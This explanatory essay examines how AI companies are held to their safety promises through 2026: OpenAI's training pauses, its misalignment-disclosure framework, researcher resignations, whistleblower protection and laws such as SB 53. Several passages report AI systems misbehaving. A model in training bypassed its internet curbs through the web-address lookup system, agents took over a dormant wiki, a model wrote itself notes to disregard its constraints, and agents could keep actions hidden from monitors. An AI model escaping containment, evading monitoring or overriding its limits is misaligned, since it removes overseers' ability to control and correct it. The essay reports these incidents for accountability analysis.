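The Hugging Face break-in came between the June plan and the September essay. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explained that the company was also responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had committed to pause training any model that reached that level. So when Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "continue" to withhold scaling, he was partly describing what it had just done under existing policy.

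The pause and the new safeguards cost OpenAI money. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said it had "incurred great cost", and experts estimated that it used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing to investigate the break-in. Even the higher figure is about 0.1% of the $12.3 billion operating loss that OpenAI reportedly made in the second quarter. The delay to its research may have cost far more, but outsiders can't estimate how much.

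Yicai's *Slamming on the Brakes* (Liu, 2026) reports the loss and describes online commenters' doubts. Some asked what evidence would let anyone outside OpenAI verify that its systems were now secure. One wondered whether other companies would start to cite safety when a training run had simply gone badly. Altman said the pause would affect later releases, but that he still expected new models soon. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

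A second pause followed less than three weeks after the essay. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to have no access to the live internet used the system that looks up web addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quoted the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not get online. OpenAI permanently stopped that training run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

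The incident tested a rule that OpenAI had announced in August. If monitors reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In September, the run failed to stop automatically, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI disclosed this itself. Because the August rule set a time limit, readers could see by how much the company had missed its own standard, which they could not do with Pachocki's "as needed".

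OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). This again left the judgement to OpenAI itself. The company tested its defences by having teams of AI agents attack them, and fixed the weaknesses they found. It restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

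The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses OpenAI's own figure for the length of the pause, which counts from the day of the incident. The wider pause seems to have begun around 25 September, when the company announced it, and to have lasted about six days.

On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of part of OpenAI's system, done earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

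These pauses are evidence that OpenAI will interrupt important work without waiting for its rivals, but weaker evidence that it will act on Pachocki's broader concern. Both pauses followed failures to contain its models, and OpenAI resumed work within weeks, although nobody had solved the alignment and monitoring problems he described. The pauses were also too short to test Karnofsky's prediction that a company pausing alone would look deluded and encourage its competitors.

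### Reporting rules and mandatory audits

OpenAI had a more immediate reason to talk about openness. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that they had found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

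The Business Times reported in *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* that company officials had known about the wiki and chosen not to tell the public. OpenAI said this was because the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

OpenAI published the rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on individual cases. In one case, an unreleased model left instructions for its own later work that told it to disregard its normal constraints. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

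The framework is a much better standard for judging OpenAI than the promise in Pachocki's essay. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI set no timetable for complex cases, which may well include the most serious ones. Its staff also decide which cases to publish, so outsiders may never learn of a case that the company wrongly withheld.

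Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and critic of the AI industry, had already questioned whether OpenAI's lobbying matched its warnings. Axios reported that in the days after Pachocki published, Bores accused the company of trying to weaken or block proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

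The charge is serious because Pachocki named third-party auditors as one way to enforce the safety bars he wanted. But the lobbying presumably came before the essay, and a company can support audits in general while opposing a particular state's bill, for example because it prefers a single national rule. To show that OpenAI ignored its chief scientist's advice, a critic would need to know what each bill required, what changes the company sought, and what it did about such bills after 6 September.

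In the same article, OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said the lack of such a policy was "the big issue" and that OpenAI was not alone in lacking one. OpenAI introduced its reporting framework a week later. Neither its response in the article nor the framework addresses Bores's point. Under the framework, OpenAI chooses what to disclose, whereas a mandatory audit would let somebody else look for what the company had missed or left out. The METR and Redwood review shows that OpenAI will accept outside scrutiny when it can choose the terms.

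Many admirers of Pachocki's essay wanted action to follow. One commentator thought it was probably the best piece on the overall situation written from inside a major AI company, but wanted OpenAI to make commitments to show it had taken the message in. They suggested using SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, to turn talk of slowing down into hard commitments. Another reader was extremely happy to see OpenAI's leaders speak this way, but thought AI companies were doing close to the bare minimum on slowdowns, regulation and audits.

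Publishing the essay carried some risk for OpenAI. A careless company would be reluctant to admit that its main method of monitoring models was becoming less reliable, and critics can quote the admission whenever OpenAI releases a more capable model. But investors may be impressed that a company's systems are approaching self-improvement, especially since the essay appeared three days after OpenAI released a new one. Pachocki's specific admissions about monitoring are therefore better evidence of candour than his general warnings about the power of AI.

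### What endorsing an employee letter adds

Pachocki had also signed "Pacing the Frontier", the employee statement of 28 July 2026, which has more than 1,300 signers, some of them anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The signers wanted the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development, so the companies were endorsing action by the government. Their endorsement didn't oblige them to slow down or accept an audit.

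At most, the endorsements made the companies more answerable. If either company later lobbied against a bill that would create those means, reporters could ask how this fitted with its endorsement. The companies may not face that choice soon, because the federal government has shown little interest in slowing down. In September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country could not pause because China wouldn't. As long as Washington refuses, a company can keep supporting the request while giving up almost nothing.

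A junior employee who signs may be taking a risk at work and has few other ways to influence the industry, whereas a chief scientist can change what the company trains. Within about three months, Pachocki put his name to three documents that differed on who is responsible for slowing down.

| Document | Who speaks | Who would slow AI down | What OpenAI undertakes to do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| June plan | OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, as "we" | Developers acting together through an international organisation | Nothing |
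| "Pacing the Frontier" | Employees of several companies | Developers, by means the US government would help to build | Nothing |
| "An Alien Mind" | The chief scientist, mostly as "I" | Companies voluntarily at first, then under mandatory safety bars | Withhold scaling "as needed" |

### A pledge to stop if others do

Employees can also make commitments about their own work. Under a May 2026 proposal, researchers would pledge to stop work if enough of their colleagues did the same. A researcher who stops alone may lose a job without changing anything, and the condition removes that reason for staying silent. Some crowdfunding sites similarly charge donors only if a project reaches its target.

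The effect of a pledge to stop work depends heavily on how many signatures trigger it. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. Of these, 200 would stop if at least 200 people did, another 300 would stop only if at least 500 did, and the rest would never stop. With a trigger of 200, only the first group signs and stops. With a trigger of 500, both groups do. With a trigger of 600, the pledge never takes effect, even though half the researchers would stop under some condition. The organisers would have to choose the number without knowing who would accept it.

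A pledge of this kind could pass the test that staff plans usually fail, because the signers would impose the consequence themselves by stopping work. It would need to define stopping precisely, since resigning is different from refusing to work on one training run. Someone would also have to count the signers and confirm that they were real employees. Researchers who feared retaliation might want to sign in secret, but that would make the count harder for others to trust. Nobody could easily force a signer to stop once the pledge was triggered.

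Differences between companies make this harder. If the pledge applied to each company separately, the one with the most worried staff would probably reach its trigger first, and its less careful rivals would gain. An industry-wide trigger would reduce that problem, but many more people would have to sign.

Researchers' leverage may also shrink. When OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each human day, people still chose the projects and judged the results, so a mass walkout would have been very disruptive. If agents take over more of the choosing and judging, a company could operate with fewer of the people who might refuse.

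## What staff departures show, with and without a published plan

Resigning is one of the few consequences employees can impose on their own if a company doesn't follow a safety plan. Defenders of staff plans argue that a published plan also helps outsiders interpret a resignation, because they can compare what the departing employee thought necessary with what the company did.

### Why people leave

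A researcher may quit because the company broke a promise, or because they came to see the danger or the company's strategy differently, even though the company kept every promise. Others leave because they have a better offer, their shares have vested (become theirs to keep), they are exhausted, or they can't stand their manager. People often have several reasons and don't always announce the real ones.

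| Reason for leaving | What outsiders would expect to see | How a yardstick helps |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | The company fell short before the resignation | Shows whether it did |
| Changed beliefs | The leaver's views differ from earlier ones | A staff plan by the leaver records the earlier views |
| Money | A better-paid job, or an exit soon after shares vest | Hardly at all |
| Personal reasons | Often nothing | Hardly at all |

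A company pledge is the better guide to whether the company broke its word, but a staff plan better shows whether its author has changed, because it is a signed and dated record of what that person believed. A researcher who asked for outside audits in a 2024 plan, and complains in a resignation letter two years later that there are still none, has kept the same standards. One who instead calls for a worldwide ban that the plan never mentioned has changed them.

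A hypothetical example shows how much a published target can help a reader judge why a researcher quit. Suppose that 100 researchers quit, 20 of them over a broken promise and 80 for other reasons. Their companies had missed a published target in 18 of the 20 cases, but also in 24 of the 80, because companies often miss targets. A reader who learns that a company missed its target should raise the chance that a broken promise caused the resignation from 20% to 43% (18 out of 42). A reader who learns that the company met it should lower the chance to 3% (2 out of 58). In this example, meeting a target does much more to rule out a broken promise as the cause than missing one does to establish it.

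### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike signed the announcement and led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical problems within four years, mainly by building an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research. Leike had proposed much the same approach in his newsletter the year before. OpenAI made the core of that staff plan a company commitment by pledging it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

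The team lasted less than a year. On 15 May 2024, Leike posted only that he had resigned (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). Two days later he wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research, but that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*) and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

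Leike gave no percentage in his quoted posts, but OpenAI had given one in its pledge, so reporters had a specific figure to ask about. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received close to 20%. The team got its computing power from a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. The team still published research, including experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

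The promise was hard to check even though it gave a number. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. On the reading most generous to the team, it owed alignment research 20 units a year for four years. If it owed only 20 units in total, spread evenly over the four years, it should have supplied a little over four by the time Leike left. If it could save most of them for the final year, one or two might have been enough.

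In the announcement, OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem, not exclusively to the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many others to contribute. The sources' accounts therefore show that OpenAI kept its main alignment team short of computing power. They are damaging, but they don't quite prove that OpenAI broke the pledge.

Office politics could also explain the team's shortage. Sutskever had voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's difficulties grew worse after that, and that without Sutskever it had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning, in which case the dispute can't have caused it.

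Leike's writing makes it less likely that he left because his beliefs had changed. Before the pledge, he argued for using AI to do alignment research. He then built a team around the idea at OpenAI, and he still held to it at Anthropic in 2026. His 2022 proposal is a modest example of a staff plan that helps outsiders interpret a departure, though Leike didn't use it that way. It helps only partly, because it was about research methods and his complaint was about the company's priorities.

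Sutskever gave almost the opposite impression when he left that week, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". He may have meant it, or he may have been polite, and OpenAI's exit terms at the time discouraged criticism. His farewell alone gave readers no reason to suspect a problem with the pledge he had signed.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the computing power. It answered more directly only when US senators asked about the pledge later that year.

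Others had already left or soon followed. Daniel Kokotajlo quit in April 2024 after losing trust that OpenAI's leaders would handle AGI responsibly. By August, Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures, including John Schulman, another cofounder. Unrelated personal reasons are a less convincing explanation when so many people leave within months. A shared cause could be a broken promise, but it could also be the fight over Altman or a competitor that was hiring.

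### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes nearly all of his thread. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but felt obliged to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

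Coxon named no broken policy, missed deadline or staff plan, although he could have cited Anthropic's decision less than seven months earlier to give up its general duty to pause. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

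The researcher had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with the Wall Street Journal. But he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. By his account, he left because of this change in his beliefs, so he would have had the same reason to go even if Anthropic had kept every promise in its policy.

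Money is an unlikely motive. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that Coxon was also leaving the industry, so he wasn't going to a rival. He did keep his shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is evidence that he believed what he wrote, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate, and in four months he could have seen only part of how Anthropic works.

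### The replies from Hubinger, Marks and Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In the same post, he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, though he believed it was trying its best. He considered the risk from present models low, as Anthropic had said in its latest Risk Report, but he worried about superintelligence emerging from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than the company had expected.

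Samuel Marks, who leads oversight research at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He added that many of their staff "desperately want to slow down".

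Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that the company later told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On 13 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei also said that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible player and had been criticising the industry as a whole, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. Coxon's thread contains no such praise. He credited Anthropic's staff with understanding the danger, but he included Anthropic when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

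The day before the interview, Amodei had published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing for slowing progress without halting it. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Anthropic unilaterally committed in the essay to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. The blogger paddo wrote that Amodei's agreement with Coxon had "cost nothing and changed nothing".

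That judgement now looks too harsh. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These steps demanded more of Anthropic than an expression of agreement, though they fall well short of the ban Coxon had suggested. They came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so they could not have lowered the price the company got for its shares. Coxon's resignation may have contributed, but so may the summer's hacking incidents and the public alarm that followed.

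Amodei still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He believed AI could be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't see what a company's leaders believe, so they can't tell whether that has happened. A departing employee could help by reporting what executives say in private. Coxon said he had heard executives and senior researchers express fear privately, but he didn't say that Anthropic's leaders had stopped believing safe AI was possible.

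### Whether candour earns too much trust

Hubinger and Marks made Anthropic somewhat more accountable. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is dated and comes from someone responsible for the work. If Anthropic later trains a system it expects to be superintelligent, a reporter can ask what plan the company has and when it got one. But the two researchers spoke only for themselves, and Amodei answered questions on CNN by choice.

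Sceptics see the warnings as advertising. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports their criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competition. Axios itself considered the warnings impossible to validate but reckless to ignore.

The criticism applies better to some of the statements than to others. Saying that AI could kill everyone also advertises how powerful it is, and Hubinger's estimate was hardly new. Nolan pointed out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control of AI. Saying that the company has no plan for superintelligence is much worse advertising, so it is better evidence of candour, as are Pachocki's admissions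 about monitoring.

A company that lets its researchers say such things in public deserves some credit for honesty. But readers can easily infer from that honesty that the company is handling the danger well, and Hubinger's reply is evidence against that inference. Amodei encouraged it when he cited Coxon's resignation as a compliment to Anthropic. If people trust Anthropic to solve a problem because its staff admit that it hasn't, the company has gained from their candour in the way critics of safety-washing describe. The exchange didn't keep investors away from Anthropic, which raised $81 billion ten weeks later in the largest initial public offering on record.

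The exchange also shows that a departure alone may reveal little about the danger. Coxon and Hubinger largely agreed about the risk, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed because they disagreed about whether it was right to keep working at a company in the race. Someone who counted only resignations would have missed Hubinger's concern about the risk.

### Other departures in 2025 and 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, the same month the company rewrote its policy on pausing, but the coverage of his departure doesn't support the conclusion that he left because of the rewrite. The Greek account of the Wall Street Journal interview mentions, without naming him, a safety researcher who left Anthropic earlier that year to devote himself to poetry, warning that the world was in danger. This description fits someone changing the direction of his life at least as well as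 someone leaving over a broken promise. A departure and a policy change can happen close together by chance, particularly at a company that changes its policy often.

Axios noted that other AI researchers, particularly from Google, had also resigned over safety, but after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. That makes their resignations weaker evidence of conviction than Coxon's, but they may know more because they had worked inside their companies for longer.

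Public attention to departures has not depended on whether the lab had published a commitment it could be checked against. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's explanation and 1 million for Sharma's resignation. Paddo attributed the difference to the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon. OpenAI's pledge was useful in another way, because it let Kahn ask people inside the company a factual question, while Coxon's charge that Anthropic was gambling with people's lives led mostly to more opinions.

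None of these former employees appears to have judged an employer against a staff plan. Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities and its treatment of his team, but the comparison with the company's pledge came from reporters. Coxon objected to the race itself, and the accounts of Sharma's departure don't mention a plan. Someone less well known may have made such a judgement, but without an example, the defenders' claim about departures is only a possibility.

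### When the author of a plan leaves

Leike and Sutskever both left OpenAI within 11 months of signing the Superalignment announcement. Because OpenAI had made the pledge as a company, it remained answerable for it after they left, as it does for the four-year goal, which falls due in July 2027. OpenAI also specified in the announcement what success would require, including evidence that convinces other researchers. Reporters can still ask the company what became of the goal.

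The company could say that about a staff plan, since the author's departure gives it no new duty to explain itself. It still has to answer for any policies it based on the plan. The author's successor may disagree with the plan and has no obligation to defend it. The author may be freer to criticise after leaving, but can no longer see whether former colleagues are carrying out the work.

The plan also becomes weaker evidence of what the company's experts think once its author leaves. If the author left two years ago, the company can more easily answer questions about the plan by saying that its current staff know better. Colleagues who still agree with a departing author could prevent this by publishing an updated version under their own names.

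## Whistleblowing and the legal weight of a personal plan

Whistleblowing is when a current or former member of an organisation discloses wrongdoing or serious danger inside it to somebody who may be able to act. A researcher who tells a regulator that the company skipped a required test is blowing the whistle, even if they stay in the job. Resigning and calling the industry reckless is criticism, which an outsider could make from published documents. Jacob Coxon did not report any specific misconduct when he left Anthropic, although Axios described him as a whistleblower. Publishing a staff plan isn't whistleblowing either, because the plan describes what the company ought to do, not what it has done wrong.

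A whistleblower needs a standard the company should have met, evidence that it fell short, someone to tell, and protection from retaliation. A staff plan can provide only the standard, and it has less legal weight than the company's own policy.

| What a whistleblower needs | What a staff plan supplies | What California law supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | One expert's opinion of what is necessary | A duty on the largest developers to follow their own published frameworks |
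| Evidence | At most, an idea of what to look for | Some published reports to compare with the framework |
| Recipient | None | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company |
| Protection | None | A ban on retaliation against some employees |

### Contracts that kept staff quiet

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. This put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released most former staff from the non-disparagement terms.

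A non-disparagement agreement can restrict more speech than a confidentiality agreement, because it can forbid criticism that reveals no secrets. A former OpenAI employee bound by a non-disparagement agreement could not safely say that the company had ignored a colleague's published plan, even if that was obvious to everyone.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted companies to let staff voice such concerns publicly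 as long as they protected trade secrets, and not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Sam Bowman's Checklist, which appeared three months later, is an example of the open discussion they wanted.

Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). Its current scaling policy also rules out contracts that stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But employees whose contracts let them speak freely may still fear losing their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues,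 who are campaigning for stronger protection, don't claim to know which account is true, but they argue that an employee in this position can almost never prove retaliation.

### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it (enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping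 its developer's control.

SB 53 gives a scaling framework a legal force that a staff plan lacks. Suppose an employee's essay recommends testing every model for sabotage before colleagues start using it, but the company's framework requires the test only before public release. The company could skip the earlier test and still comply with its framework. If it had copied the recommendation into the framework, skipping the test would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face it.

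The company can also later remove the requirement. It must publish the revised framework within 30 days and justify the change, but SB 53 doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic gave up its general duty to pause. Enforcement may even encourage vaguer frameworks, since a requirement with no clear meaning is hard to break.

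SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they comply with their frameworks. Both bans exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The text doesn't specify when an employee's words count as the developer's. An essay on a personal site with a disclaimer probably wouldn't count, but a chief scientist's essay on the company's site that says what the company will do could. In either case, the author's opinion that a precaution is necessary is much harder to prove false than a claim that the company has already taken it.

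The special protection for whistleblowers covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe their information shows it. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists or the public. If an employee proves that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This rule helps with the problem of proof Sayidali and colleagues describe, although concerns about child safety would usually fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic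 risk.

A staff plan can help a whistleblower who reports a danger. Suppose a safety researcher learns that the company has switched off a monitoring system. A year earlier, the head of monitoring had published an essay explaining how a model could escape without it. The essay doesn't make the switch-off a violation of SB 53, but it is evidence that the researcher's fear was reasonable. The researcher would still need to show that the danger was specific, which a general warning about superhuman AI would not do.

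Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes had weakened the safeguards critics wanted. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticized the law but considered the secure reporting channels and the duty to tell staff about their rights a step forward. Employees outside the covered group keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, so a software engineer can still report that a company has broken SB 53.

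The public may learn little from such reports. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the attorney general must publish only an anonymised annual summary.

### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before release, as Fortune (2026) reported.

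OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It had explained in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should then have clarified the rule before releasing the model. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

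The group based its allegation entirely on two official documents that OpenAI had published, so it needed no leak. A staff member's essay calling for the same safeguards might have supported the group's view that they were important, but it could not have created the legal duty. Even though a law backed the framework, it was hard to judge OpenAI against it on the central point, because readers disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

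### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same duty to comply with a published framework and the same ban on misleading statements. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

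Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendments removed the original law's protections for employees and contractors who reported safety concerns, along with a yearly independent audit. New York's general labour law still protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The amendments also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a court might have had to decide what was reasonable regardless of what the company's framework required, and published advice from the company's own experts would have been useful evidence. Under the amended law, the first question is whether the company followed its own framework.

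The state is preparing to enforce the act. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state research centre will help review the companies' frameworks, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits from the start of 2027.

European regulators have stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, access the models to evaluate them and order corrective measures. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU AI Act imposes duties directly on providers, so a company can't escape them by rewriting its framework. A staff plan could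 help the Commission decide what to ask for, but departing from the plan doesn't in itself break the act.

Article 87 of the act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches. The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, though some member states may be slow to implement the change. It can also protect people who go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The Commission's AI Office has an encrypted reporting tool and should normally tell people within three months what it has done about a report, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But protection from retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law,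 as the whistleblower support group AIWI explains. Most staff at Anthropic's and OpenAI's Californian headquarters would therefore have to rely on American law.

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger, according to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Covering unaddressed dangers responds to the Right to Warn letter's complaint that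 the worst risks might not break any law. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not use contracts to make staff waive their rights, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it specially protects | Maximum penalty for the developer's violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
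| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August | Employees, contractors and suppliers under EU law | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, last reported pending in November | Current and former employees and contractors | None for poor safety, since the bill deals with retaliation |

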